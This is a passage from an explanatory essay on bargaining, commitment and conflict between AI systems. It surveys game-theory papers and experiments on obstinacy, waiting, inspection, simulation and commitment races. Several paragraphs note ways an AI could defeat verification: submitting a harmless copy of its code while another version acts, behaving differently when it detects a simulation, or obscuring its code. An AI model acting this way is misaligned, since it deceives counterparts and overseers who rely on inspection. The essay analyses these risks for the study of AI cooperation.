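Pei also describes a far worse equilibrium when one side already holds everything. If committing costs 2% of the prize's value, very patient bargainers each commit to demanding everything about 98% of the time. They destroy nearly every prize, and even the side favoured by the status quo gets almost nothing. The threat of this outcome could deter bargainers from claiming everything in the first place, but Pei's main result does not rely on it. That result uses an equilibrium in which the side with nothing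 nearly always gives way. The rules, costs and patience are the same in both equilibria, so whether the parties fight depends on what each expects of the other.

### Irrevocability and mistaken expectations

In these models, conflict arises when both sides bind themselves before seeing what the other has done, and each has some reason to try even though its counterpart is probably trying too. In Crawford's model, each side hopes to be stuck with its demand while its counterpart can still back down. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's, each hopes that its counterpart's attempt to commit will fail. Irrevocable commitments do not produce conflict on their own. Dutta's bargainers with high, known costs settle peacefully, and Pei's can use binding demands to protect an even split.

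Whether firmer commitments make conflict more likely depends on what happens after bargainers make incompatible demands. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, the probability of conflict rises with the reliability of commitment attempts, from 25% to 81% in the example above. In Dutta's model with a continuous range of costs, conflict disappears when high costs are likely enough. But Dutta's bargainers can choose whether to retreat after learning each other's demands, and they take that choice into account when setting their demands. Two AIs that have each locked a successor into demanding 60% have no such choice, so Ellingsen and Miettinen's assumptions fit them better. This is one reason for interest in commitments that deliberately leave room to respond. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, however, a bargainer that stays flexible cannot commit after observing its counterpart, as it can in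 some other models.

Most of these results also assume equilibrium, which means that each side correctly anticipates the other's strategy, including how often it will randomise. But when there are several equilibria, as in Chicken, rational agents may have different ones in mind. The result for commitment attempts that may fail requires only that both bargainers are rational and can rely on each other to be.

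Clifton treats miscoordination as a separate cause of conflict and gives incompatible commitments as the central example. In miscoordination, each agent makes the best choice given its beliefs about the other's strategy, but at least one of those beliefs is badly wrong. Other rational conflicts can occur even when agents know each other's strategies. For instance, one country may knowingly risk a war because it cannot tell how willing its rival is to fight.

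In the earlier game of Chicken, a small change in the drivers' beliefs can make crashes far more frequent. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each swerves two thirds of the time, and they crash in one game out of nine. Going straight is better for a driver who thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to swerve. If each puts that chance at 70%, both go straight and they crash every time.

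Bargainers may learn each other's military strength or willingness to fight through inspections, but in Clifton's view this does not remove the risk of incompatible commitments. Clifton warns that a greater ability to make credible commitments could even increase the risk, because it also makes incompatible ones easier to make.

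## What waiting reveals about a counterpart

In the earlier example, an agent that waited found out immediately, and without losing any units, whether its counterpart was bound to a demand for 60 of the 100 units. When one counterpart in ten was bound, this information raised the agent's average from 40 units to 49. It is worth those 9 units only if it is true and arrives in time for the agent to use it.

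The agent can't rely on asking a counterpart whether it is bound. A flexible counterpart may get 60 units instead of 50 if the agent believes it is bound, so it has a reason to lie. The agent has to watch what the counterpart does over time, examine how it works, or predict what it will do.

### Waiting to see who concedes

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) studied bargainers who can learn about each other only by holding out. Each side is either flexible or obstinate. An obstinate bargainer always makes the same demand and rejects anything less. Flexible bargainers start by copying the obstinate ones. If they didn't, the other side would believe anyone who made an obstinate demand and give in, so flexible bargainers would soon start making it too.

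A flexible bargainer also gains little if it stops pretending to be obstinate and proposes an even split. Abreu and Gul show that when both sides can make offers frequently, the first to reveal its flexibility concedes almost at once. Its counterpart may be obstinate, and even a flexible counterpart will keep insisting on 60 if it expects the other side to concede, so in effect each side chooses only when to concede.

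Suppose two agents each demand 60, each has a 10% chance of being bound, and every day of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1%. An agent that concedes gets 40. Waiting a day reduces this by 0.4, but the agent gains 20 if its counterpart concedes first. Holding out for another day therefore breaks even if the counterpart has a 2% chance of conceding that day. In equilibrium, each side concedes at this rate, which leaves the other indifferent between conceding and holding out.

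Suppose the agent faces 100 such counterparts, 10 of them bound, and never concedes. After 35 days, about 50 have given in, all of them flexible. Of the 50 or so that remain, 10 are bound, so the agent should raise its estimate of the chance that any one of them is bound from 10% to about 20%.

| Days without a concession | Counterparts still holding out | Chance that each is bound | Present value of the 100 units |
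|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| 35 | 50 | 20% | 70 |
| 69 | 25 | 40% | 50 |
| 115 | 10 | 100% | 32 |

Both sides become certain at the same moment. If one side became certain earlier, it would concede then, and its counterpart would foresee this and stop conceding shortly before. That would interrupt the steady rate of concession that makes holding out worthwhile.

The agent learns by waiting, but the delay loses as much value as the information adds. A flexible agent in this example averages 40 units, the same as if it had conceded on the first day. Getting the information immediately, with no loss, would have added 9 units.

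An agent can do better by demanding less. *Reputational Bargaining* (Fanning and Wolitzky, 2020) explains that a bargainer is in a stronger position if it is more patient, more likely to be obstinate, or more modest in its demand. Suppose A demands 55 and B still demands 60. B now loses more from each day of delay and has less to gain by holding out, so it will hold out only if A is conceding faster. This makes A's refusal to concede stronger evidence that A is bound. To keep the two reputations in step, B must concede at the start about 23% of the time. A flexible A then averages about 43 units, and a flexible B gets 45.

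Fanning and Wolitzky also describe a variant by Kambe in which both sides start out flexible and may become bound only after they announce their demands. In this variant, the two sides choose compatible demands and agree immediately. The delay in Abreu and Gul's model thus depends on some bargainers being obstinate from the start, which lets others imitate them.

A deadline can delay this information further. In *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning 2016), flexible bargainers imitate obstinate ones and risk letting the deadline pass, which helps explain why many real negotiations settle just before time runs out. An agent watching such a counterpart may learn little until it has almost no time left to respond.

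### Obstinate players in the laboratory

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2008) tested the model on students at New York University. Pairs of players divided 30 points, and each player began by naming a demand. If the demands were incompatible, the prize shrank by 1% a second until someone conceded. Each session had 15 rounds, with new pairs each round. In some sessions, two of the players were computers that always demanded 20 and never gave in. The students knew this, and knew they had a 2 in 15 chance of meeting one.

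Adding the computers raised the share of students' demands that were for exactly 20 from 7% to 35%, and cut the share for an even split from 33% to 14%. Some students instead conceded in advance, and demands for 10, which are compatible with a counterpart's demand for 20, rose from 2% to 11%.

The students also held out for much longer than the theory predicts. When both sides demanded 20, the delay averaged 348 seconds, by which time only about 3% of the prize was left. The predicted average was at most 100 seconds. Given how often people copied the computers, roughly 31% of demands for 20 came from a computer. In equilibrium, a player would have conceded within about two minutes of stalemate, by which point they would have been certain that the other side was a computer.

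Part of the problem may have been that players did not know which demands a truly obstinate player might make. Embrey and colleagues therefore ran further sessions in which players could choose from only three or four demands, each of which had a computer player committed to it. When both sides demanded 20, the average delay fell to between 103 and 107 seconds, close to the predicted limit. But people still preferred 20 to 18 by a wide margin, which the theory could explain only if they thought that far more players were obstinate about 20. An agent that tries to learn from delay therefore needs to know how often flexible counterparts bluff and for how long. The equilibrium formula predicts both poorly for human counterparts.

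An agent may learn sooner if it has a good alternative to conceding. *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types* (Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen, 2022) reports an experiment with 392 people in Oslo and Copenhagen. Players took turns making offers, and the prize shrank by 10% after each round. In the main comparison, a quarter of a person's opponents were robots that insisted on 70% of the prize. In half of these sessions, either player could also walk away, and both then received a third of the prize's remaining value.

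A demand for 70% leaves the other side only 30%, so a self-interested player who believes the demand should walk away. A flexible player therefore gains nothing by imitating the robots, so a demand for 70% is immediately reliable evidence of obstinacy. The results broadly matched this prediction. The share of people who opened by demanding exactly 70% was 45% without the option to leave and 13% with it. Among pairs of humans, the average delay fell from 1.6 rounds to 0.3.

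But the players did not waste significantly less of the prize. Many walked away from offers that would have given them more than a third, probably because they thought the offers unfair, and these exits offset most of what they saved by agreeing sooner. Between 10% and 13% of people seemed to be obstinate themselves, since they kept making demands that others routinely rejected. When there were no robots, the option to leave did not reduce extreme demands. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that people imitate obstinacy only when they share an idea of what an obstinate player would demand.

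This remedy works only if the agent has an alternative better than what the obstinate demand leaves it. In the example with 100 units, the agent would need an alternative worth more than 40. Two AIs whose only alternative to a settlement is a destructive fight have no such option.

### Inspecting a counterpart

Clifton suggests that AGIs could let others inspect copies of them. If this worked, an agent could see whether its counterpart was committed, and to what, without waiting for a concession.

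A counterpart bound by a commitment normally wants others to know about it, because a hidden commitment wins no concessions. So if a commitment is easy to prove and proving it has no side effects, the agent can assume that a counterpart which offers no proof is flexible. Economists call this unravelling, because silence becomes as informative as disclosure.

But a bound counterpart may have other reasons to refuse. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries close to war over territory. The first does not know whether the second has a strong army. The second could let inspectors in to see, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the first could then attack. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection, and if its rival thinks it is probably weak, they go to war.

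Refusals like this make silence much less informative. Suppose that 10 of 100 counterparts are bound, but only 5 of those are willing to prove it. Of the 95 that offer no proof, 5 are bound, so an agent that sees no proof can lower its estimate from 10% to about 5%, but it can't rule out a collision.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to disclose information only to a counterpart that has made a suitable commitment. The second country would reveal its strength only if the first had committed to a settlement based on that strength and to not attacking the weak point. They prove that when agents can make both their commitments and their disclosures conditional, any efficient division can be an equilibrium, as long as it gives each side at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. The agents can then avoid conflict over hidden information, but because many divisions qualify,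 they still need to settle on the same one.

If each side will disclose only after checking that the other would do so, both could keep checking forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this with programs that have a small, shared chance of cooperating without checking any more. This makes the programs slightly exploitable, but if the chance is 1%, a party that departs from the arrangement can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

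Under one proposal, the AIs inspect each other by placing copies of themselves in a sealed digital environment. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the environment. They report back only what each side's conditions allow, and if one tries to send out anything else, the environment deletes everything inside it. This protects secrets such as the weak point without requiring a mediator to make decisions.

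Showing that the copy is genuine is harder. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent must somehow prove that the code it shares is the code that governs its behaviour. A counterpart could submit a harmless copy while a different version controls its weapons, or keep another copy offline to act later. Even honest agents may not be able to read each other's commitments if separate developers trained them, because a neural network need not store a commitment in any recognisable form.

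### How a verification lag reduces the value of waiting

Inspection also takes time. Suppose again that a deal loses 1% of its value each day and that one counterpart in ten is bound. If the inspection takes ten days, the agent's average of 49 units is worth about 44 at the start, compared with the 40 it could get by asking for that amount immediately. If the inspection takes about 20 days, it is no longer worth waiting for. These figures assume that flexible counterparts remain flexible throughout.

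The results may also be out of date. Say that bound counterparts made their commitments at times spread evenly over the past 30 days, and the agent can detect only commitments that are at least ten days old, so it misses a third of them. If it demands 50 whenever it finds nothing, it will end up in conflict with every bound counterpart it missed. With a conflict cost of 50 units, waiting then becomes better than binding when the chance of meeting a bound counterpart is about 14%, rather than 10%. A lag of 15 days hides half of the commitments and raises this threshold to about 18%, the same as for a 50% chance of noticing in the earlier calculation.

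The agent could check again just before making its demand, but the second check would have the same lag. It could rule out a new commitment only if the counterpart could prove it had made none since the inspection, or was unable to make any during the inspection.

### Simulating a counterpart

A simulation can in principle show both the commitments a counterpart has already made and whether a flexible counterpart is about to bind itself. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to run the other's code and see what it will do.

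In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI manage it. If the AI is honest, she and the company each make $25,000. If it is dishonest, the company takes the $100,000 and keeps all the profit. Without simulation, Alice expects the company to cheat and does not use the AI. If she can simulate the AI for $7,000, there is also an equilibrium in which the company cheats only 7% of the time. Alice simulates the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. She gains $16,250 on average, and the company gains $25,000.

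The company cheats just often enough that Alice's information is worth the $7,000 she pays for it. If it cheated less, she would stop checking, and it would then be tempted to cheat more. Alice is still better off than she would be without simulation, because the prospect of a check keeps the company mostly honest. The war of attrition has a similar balance, since the chance of a concession exactly offsets the loss from each day of delay.

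Simulation is similarly limited as a way to expose bluffs in bargaining. Suppose an agent would normally accept the 40 units left by a demand for 60, but could get 50 if it discovered the counterpart was bluffing. Each exposed bluff gains it 10 units, so a simulation that costs 1 unit is worth running only when more than 10% of the counterparts that demand 60 are bluffing. If the simulation costs 5 units, more than half must be bluffing. A counterpart may be able to raise this cost by deliberately obscuring its code.

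An agent can also lose if its counterpart knows that it simulates. In Chicken, if one driver is certain to simulate the other and respond to what it sees, the second driver can go straight, leaving the first to swerve or crash.

Simulation reveals less when a counterpart acts on random numbers that nobody else can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar investment in which Alice gains $20,000 if her counterpart is honest and loses $100,000 if it cheats. She can learn how likely it is to cheat, but not whether it will. The counterpart can then lower its rate of honesty from 100% to about 83%, where trusting it breaks even. At that rate Alice can't recover the cost of a simulation, so she has no reason to run one, and the only equilibrium is for her to walk away.

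Alice does better if she can also trust the counterpart with a smaller amount. Suppose she would gain $10,000 from this if the counterpart were honest and lose $25,000 if it cheated. To persuade her to invest the full sum, the counterpart must now be honest at least 88% of the time, and at that rate she profits on average. Simulation can then benefit both sides if it is cheap enough. A bargainer that unpredictably randomizes whether to bind itself poses the same difficulty as Alice's counterpart. Simulating it gives the agent an accurate value for *p*, the chance that it is bound, but the agent still has to decide what to do about the risk.

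Simulating the wrong agent is also useless. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a counterpart could supply fake code or change its code after sharing it. A capable AI might also recognise that it was in a simulation and behave differently there. They expect this to become harder to prevent as AI systems grow more capable and situations more complicated.

Running the simulation may take too long as well. Clifton suggests that the only way to find out how willing a very complex civilisation is to fight may be to simulate it in many hypothetical situations, which would take a lot of computation. Less advanced AIs could become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can examine an opponent's inner workings or build successors that are easier to inspect. Even if they could build such successors, doing so might take enough time and effort to put them at a serious disadvantage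 against a rival that did not. Until they can inspect each other, they would have to learn about each other mainly by holding out, as human negotiators do.

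## When committing early beats waiting

An agent that waits may learn exactly what its counterpart has done and still end up with less than if it had committed first. *Commitment Robust Equilibria and Endogenous Timing* (Van Damme and Hurkens, 1993) studies players who can move in either of two periods. Moving early forces the other player to respond, while moving late lets a player choose the best reply to what the other has done. The paper finds that most equilibria in which players randomise are no longer viable when players can choose when to move. In the earlier game of Chicken, for example, a driver who randomises gets about 4.7 on average, while one who visibly commits to going straight gets 7.

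### Committing before the size of the prize is known

In several models of this choice, the parties do not yet know how much there is to divide. In one, Güth and Ritzberger's *Preemption or Wait and See?* (1999), two parties must share a surplus of random size. Each can commit to a demand before the size is known, or wait until both can see it. Committing early is risky because negotiations break down if the surplus turns out too small. Güth and Ritzberger nevertheless found that when the uncertainty is small enough, committing early is better whatever the other party does.

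Suppose two parties are dividing a surplus that is equally likely to be anything from 98 to 102 units. Before either names a figure, both reveal whether they will commit early. If both wait, they split the surplus evenly and average 50 each. If only one commits, it can safely demand 98, which leaves the other party an average of 2. If both commit, each can safely demand 49.

| | B waits | B commits |
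|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 2, 98 |
| **A commits** | 98, 2 | 49, 49 |

If B waits, A gets 98 by committing and 50 by waiting. If B commits, A gets 49 by committing and 2 by waiting. B faces the same payoffs, so both commit, and each gets one unit less than if both had waited. A party that waits learns the exact surplus, but this information is worth far less than the 48 units it could gain by being the only one to commit.

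When the surplus is harder to predict, Güth and Ritzberger found that the outcome depends on its probability distribution and on the parties' attitudes to risk. Suppose any amount from 0 to 200 is equally likely, and the other party is going to wait. The best binding demand is 100, which succeeds half the time and so yields 50 on average, the same as waiting. A risk-averse party would wait, because it would then get some amount between 0 and 100 instead of either 100 or nothing. But if the surplus is equally likely to be 20 or 180, demanding 180 yields 90 on average, compared with 50 from waiting.

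*On the Nash bargaining solution with noise* (Güth, Ritzberger and van Damme, 2004) treats waiting as one more strategy in a Nash demand game with an uncertain surplus. When the uncertainty is small, the game has two strict equilibria, in which either party would lose by changing its strategy. In each, one party takes almost everything.

With a surplus of 98 to 102 units, an even division is not stable when the parties choose their demands and their timing together. If B expected A to commit to a demand of 49, B would do better to wait and take the remainder, which averages 51. But if A expects B to wait, A will demand 98. B should still wait, because the remainder averages 2 units, while a binding demand of its own would yield at most 1 on average. The opposite outcome, in which B gets 98 and A waits, is stable for the same reason.

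In the 2002 version of the paper, Güth and colleagues also consider commitments that settle only who makes the first offer. The parties then come close to the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that gives parties in identical positions equal shares. Parties commit in all of these cases, even though doing so may cause negotiations to break down.

If both parties commit, their expectations of each other can determine how often their demands exceed the prize. In *Collective Risk-Taking with Threshold Effects*, Bochet, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2015) found that demand games with an uncertain prize typically have both "cautious" and "dangerous" equilibria. Suppose the prize has a 60% chance of being 80 units and a 40% chance of being 120. If each party expects the other to demand 40, both will demand 40 and always get it. If each expects the other to demand 60, both will demand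 60, get nothing three times out of five and average 24.

In all these models, the unknown is the size of the surplus, which the parties cannot influence. The agent in the earlier calculation instead did not know whether its counterpart had already bound itself. Committing is not dominant for that agent, because waiting could avoid a conflict. But the models show how much an agent may gain by being first. With binding demands of 60 and a conflict cost of 50, committing was better than waiting only if the chance of meeting a bound counterpart was below 10%. If both demands are for 98, that threshold rises to 48%, because successful commitment brings 48 units more than an even split and an agent that waits would get only 2 from a bound counterpart.

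The threshold is this high only if a flexible counterpart would accept 2 units out of 100. A selfish counterpart would, but the experiments described below suggest that most people would not.

### How flexible agents attract greedy ones

The models so far compare single choices. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, asked which strategies would survive if agents bargained repeatedly with different opponents and the successful strategies spread. Obstinate agents make the same demand of everyone. Responsive agents recognise an obstinate opponent's strategy and take whatever it leaves them, and they split evenly with each other. When the size of the prize is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an even split.

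For example, suppose some agents in a population are responsive and the others always demand 50 out of 100. Everyone gets 50. A newcomer that always demands 100 gets everything from responsive agents and nothing from the others. If more than half of the population is responsive, the newcomer averages more than 50 and its strategy spreads. If most agents always demand 50, the newcomer does worse than everyone else and its strategy dies out.

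Obstinate agents therefore don't drive out responsive ones entirely. As Dawid and Dermietzel (2004) explain in *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?*, the stable populations in Ellingsen's model are those in which more than half of the agents insist on exactly half of the surplus and the rest are responsive. The responsive minority does as well as the majority, but only because the majority makes it unprofitable to demand more than half.

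Dawid and Dermietzel then simulated 100 agents over 50,000 periods. The agents copied strategies that had done well and occasionally switched to a random one. When they could choose only fixed demands, almost all soon demanded half and kept doing so. When they could also be responsive, the population repeatedly went through periods of disagreement, with demands far from half.

The responsive strategy can spread by chance while everyone is getting half, since it does no worse than insisting on half. It does better against an occasional demand for 90, because a responsive agent gets 10 and an agent that insists on half gets nothing. But once responsive agents are a majority, extreme demands become profitable. Dawid and Dermietzel also describe simulations by Carpenter (2002) with 1,000 agents and no random switches. These settled on an even split, but only if enough agents insisted on half.

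Responsive agents have an extra advantage when the size of the prize varies. If there are only 90 units, two agents that each insist on 50 get nothing, while a responsive agent can take 40 and let the other have its 50. Ellingsen found that responsive agents survive alongside greedy obstinate ones when the environment is noisy enough, explaining in an earlier version (Ellingsen 1995) that "flexibility attracts greediness". Some bargaining then ends in conflict.

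The agents in this model can always recognise each other's strategies, so they face no uncertainty about their counterparts' dispositions. An agent that could conceal its flexibility would not attract greedy demands in the same way. A single flexible agent loses nothing in a population where nearly everyone insists on half, because greedy strategies cannot spread there. It is at risk if its counterparts can tell that it is flexible and choose their demands accordingly, or if so many agents are flexible that greedy demands are worthwhile even against strangers.

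### When an agent gains by refusing to look

Good proved that free information cannot hurt a lone agent, provided that looking for it does not affect the facts. This condition can fail in bargaining, where a counterpart may demand more because it knows that the agent will look.

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people understand this. Participants at the University of Copenhagen played a demand game for 100 points. One player made a demand, then a second player did. Before the first player moved, the second decided whether to see the first demand. In one version of the game, the first player learned what the second had decided.

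A selfish second player who sees a demand for 99 can do no better than ask for 1, so the first player can safely demand 99. But if the first player knows that the second will not look, an extreme demand cannot make the second player back down, and both have reason to settle on an even split. The second player should therefore refuse to look if the first player can observe this decision. Otherwise, refusing does not affect the first demand, so the second player should look.

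In the version where first players could observe the decision, fewer than 40% of second players initially refused to look, but more than 85% refused by the end of the 15 rounds. The table gives the average results for this version.

| Second player's decision | First player's demand | First player's earnings | Second player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| To look | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Not to look | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |

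Second players earned about 15 points more when they refused to look. First players earned no less, because their larger demands had often led to conflict.

When first players could not observe whether second players had looked at their demand, only 18% of second players refused to look. First players still demanded about 60, and the second players who had not looked asked for 49 on average and earned only 21.4 points.

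Poulsen and Roos point out that a player who moves second without seeing the first move is in the same position as one who moves at the same time. Their second players were in effect choosing between waiting for information and moving simultaneously, and most learned not to wait. People may find this lesson harder to learn in more complicated settings. In an experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, participants played competing firms that could set their output early or late. Many chose to wait even though moving early was the dominant strategy. Poulsen and Roos suggest that the value of commitment was harder to see because participants also had to work out how output affected profits.

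Information can also help each agent who uses it while harming the group they belong to. *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* models a population of proposers, who make offers, and responders, who reject any offer below their threshold. A proposer who knows a responder's threshold can avoid offering too little. But when many proposers do this, responders with high thresholds do well, and their strategy spreads. The more reliable and cheaper the information is, the larger the share that responders eventually get. A designer choosing a policy for a large population of agents might therefore not want them to learn about their counterparts before acting, even though an agent dealing with one counterpart might want to.

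### When the counterpart may not see the commitment

An agent that commits first gains an advantage only if its counterpart learns of the commitment before acting. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the counterpart observes eliminates the advantage.

Suppose B is certain that A will demand 50. B sees A's actual demand 99% of the time, and otherwise sees a random number. If A demands 60 instead, B will probably see 60 but assume it is an error and still demand 50. The two demands are then incompatible, so A has no reason to demand more than 50. The same argument works if B expects A to demand 40 or 60, so the division depends on what B expects, and A cannot change it by moving first.

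This argument requires B to be certain of A's plan. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which the players randomise and the first mover keeps almost all of its advantage if the noise is small. When A sometimes varies its move, B has a reason to believe what it sees. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies a contest in which the second mover can pay for a clearer view of the first move, and finds an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

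In the laboratory experiment reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (2000) found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. Fischer, Güth and colleagues (2006) report in *From ultimatum to Nash bargaining* that second movers in that experiment ignored small amounts of noise and responded to what they saw. First movers quickly learned to exploit this, and lost their advantage only when the noise was high.

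Fischer and colleagues ran their own experiment on a different problem, in which the second mover either sees the first mover's demand accurately or sees nothing. Sixty people in Berlin, most of them economics or business students, played 60 rounds with changing partners, dividing 100 units in each round. Both players knew the chance that the second mover would see the first demand. Second movers who saw it could accept what it left them, or reject it and leave both players with nothing. Those who didn't see it had to make their own demand.

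Fischer and colleagues predicted the demands using risk dominance, a criterion for choosing between equilibria. In this game, it balances what each side could lose by asking for slightly too much. Let *w* be the chance that the second mover sees the first demand, *x*. A selfish second mover who sees a slightly larger demand will accept it, so the first mover risks losing *x* only when the second mover sees nothing. Its expected loss is (1 − *w*)*x*. A second mover who sees nothing and asks for slightly too much loses 100 − *x*. The two losses are equal when

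*x* = 100/(2 − *w*).

The predicted demand therefore rises from 50, when the second mover never sees it, to 100, when the second mover always sees it. The table compares the predictions with what happened.

| Chance that the second mover sees the demand | Predicted first demand | Average first demand | Conflict when the second mover sees nothing | Rejection when the second mover sees the demand |
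|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.9 | 58.6 | 43% | 22% |
| 70% | 76.9 | 55.7 | 38% | 11% |
| 30% | 58.8 | 50.5 | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 52.6 | 50.3 | 7% | 0% |

First movers asked for less when second movers were less likely to see their demand, but the effect was much smaller than theory predicted. Second movers often rejected a third of the prize, and those who did not see the demand mostly asked for half. First movers responded by asking for less over time. The share of first movers who typically demanded 50 at every level of visibility rose from 20% in the first 20 rounds to 43% in the last 20.

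First movers with a 90% chance of being visible demanded about 8 units more than those with a 10% chance, but they did not earn more. Their average demand multiplied by their success rate was about 44 units, compared with about 47 for the less visible group. The more visible first movers still did better than their counterparts, who were left with the smaller share, but conflict eliminated the first movers' potential gain over an even split.

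Poulsen and Roos give figures for how much a first mover can profitably demand from people. In one version of their game, second players always saw the first demand. When that demand was 65 points, about 22% of them asked for more than the remaining 35, so neither player got anything. The table shows what a first player could expect from each of several demands, with and without an additional 50-point loss from conflict.

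| First demand | Share of second players who caused conflict | Average for the first player | Average if conflict also destroyed 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 22% | 51 | 40 |
| 70 | 32% | 48 | 32 |
| 75 | 35% | 49 | 31 |
| 80 | 70% | 24 | −11 |

Even without the additional loss, the best of these demands is worth barely more than an even split. Counterparts that cared only about their own share would concede much more often. An extreme early commitment therefore makes more sense against counterparts known to be selfish than against people, who will often give up a third of the prize to avoid an unfair division.

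### Agreements that depend on not knowing

The parties may also need to commit early because new information would remove their reason for making a deal. In mutual insurance, for example, people pay into a common fund that compensates whoever suffers a loss. They have to join before they know who that will be.

Forethought gives an example with two risk-averse people. One will get 100 units and the other 25, and each has an equal chance of getting the larger amount. If they agree to share, both will get 62.5. Each values a sum at its square root, so each values the gamble the same as a certain 56.25 and prefers to share. Once they know who has the 100 units, that person has no selfish reason to agree.

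The two great powers described earlier, competing for 10,000 units, are in a similar position. Because each cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets, a power with a chance *q* of winning values the contest as much as getting 10^(4*q*) units for sure. At even odds, that is 100 units for each power, so a deal that matches the contest for both takes 200 units and leaves a surplus of 9,800 to divide. The surplus shrinks as one side becomes the favourite.

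| Favourite's chance of winning | Surplus from a deal, as a share of all resources |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 95% | 37% |
| 99% | 9% |

An even split is acceptable to both sides as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. Above that, the favourite will insist on more than half.

Forethought shows that new information reduces the surplus from a deal on average, even when it may bring the odds closer together. Suppose one side has a 90% chance of winning, and news will change this to either 81% or 99%, with equal probability. A deal made now has a surplus of about 6,000 units. After the news, the surplus will be about 8,300 at 81% or 900 at 99%, an average of roughly 4,600. The favourite may still want to wait if the two sides will divide the surplus in the same proportions later, because delay improves its bargaining position on average. But the weaker side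 can offer it a larger share now and still be better off than if they waited.

Such agreements avoid the main danger of an early demand, because both sides bind themselves to the same division. But both must still honour it after one learns that it would have won. Forethought suggests that each side could build AI systems that enforce the terms even against its own interests, or that the two could jointly create an independent enforcer. Forethought leans towards thinking this would work, but notes that each side might struggle to verify what the other's systems were doing.

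People may also sign away too much before they understand what it is worth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became very rich. A time limit can reduce this risk. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But parties that expect to renegotiate may compete for a stronger position before the review, which could cause the original agreement to break down.

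These deals depend on the parties not knowing who will come out ahead. Learning what commitments the other side has already made does not reduce the gains from sharing the risk. So an agent can have good reason to seek an early agreement about future resources while delaying any demand of its own. Surrogate goals, which give an agent something less harmful for threats to target, may also have to come early.

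### The conditions for binding first

The earlier calculation assumed that a waiting agent would get an even split from a flexible counterpart. But a counterpart that knows the agent is waiting may use the time to commit to a larger demand. It may also fail to notice the agent's commitment, or refuse to give way to it.

To include these possibilities, let *s* be what a waiting agent can expect from a counterpart that is currently flexible, and *v* the chance that this counterpart would see the agent's commitment and yield. As before, *p* is the chance that the counterpart is already bound, *d* and *D* are the agent's and the bound counterpart's incompatible demands, and *c* is the damage from conflict. If every failure to yield leads to conflict, binding is better when

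(1 − *p*)(*vd* − (1 − *v*)*c* − *s*) > *p*(100 − *D* + *c*).

The left side is the agent's expected gain from binding first against flexible counterparts, and the right side is its expected loss from conflict with bound ones. The table shows how low *p* must be when both binding demands are for 60 and conflict destroys 50 units.

| What waiting brings from a flexible counterpart | Bind if all flexible counterparts would yield and *p* is below | Bind if 90% would yield and *p* is below |
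|---|---|---|
| 50, an even split | 10% | Never |
| 40, because the counterpart will bind itself to 60 | 18% | 9% |
| 10, because the counterpart will bind itself to 90 | 36% | 30% |

The agent should commit early if it is probably moving first and its commitment is very likely to make the counterpart yield. It needs less certainty about either if waiting would expose it to a much larger demand. If the agent is sure it is first and the counterpart would split evenly anyway, a 90% chance that the counterpart yields is just below the earlier 91% threshold.

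The value of waiting also depends on what the agent could learn. It loses little by acting before it knows whether the surplus is 98 or 102, but it could lose a lot if it doesn't yet know whether the counterpart has demanded 40 or 60.

An agent that fears exploitation can commit to demanding only half. Suppose it expects only 10 units if it waits, because its counterpart will commit to demanding 90. If the agent commits to demanding 50 and every flexible counterpart accepts, committing early is better than waiting as long as *p* is below about 31%. If it commits to demanding 65 and flexible counterparts reject that demand as often as people did in Poulsen and Roos's game, the threshold is about 25%. The smaller demand is the better early commitment here because people rarely reject an even split.

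If the counterpart also worries about what will happen while it waits, it has the same reason to hurry. In *On preemption in discrete and continuous time*, Steg (2016) credits Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) with the result that such pre-emption erodes the value of an option to wait.

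## How a race to commit changes the calculation

An agent that commits early to avoid being exploited gives its counterpart a reason to commit even earlier. Kokotajlo argues that this can lead to a commitment race, in which each side tries to commit first and so commits sooner than would be best for both.

### Why agents that yield attract a race

The argument is about agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Kokotajlo describes them as both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats, even those set up purely to exploit them. Concern for reputation often stops them from giving in, since a child who hands over lunch money today may have to hand it over again tomorrow. But reputation matters less when a single dispute is important enough, or when no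 future counterpart will hear about it.

Of two such agents, the one that commits first largely controls what the other does, but both would benefit from learning more before committing. Kokotajlo expects them to take that benefit into account, but thinks the wish to be first will still make them commit much too soon. He compares their position to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game by taking the larger share of a pot or let the pot grow. Both do well if they let it grow for a long time, but each gains by ending the game one turn before the other would.

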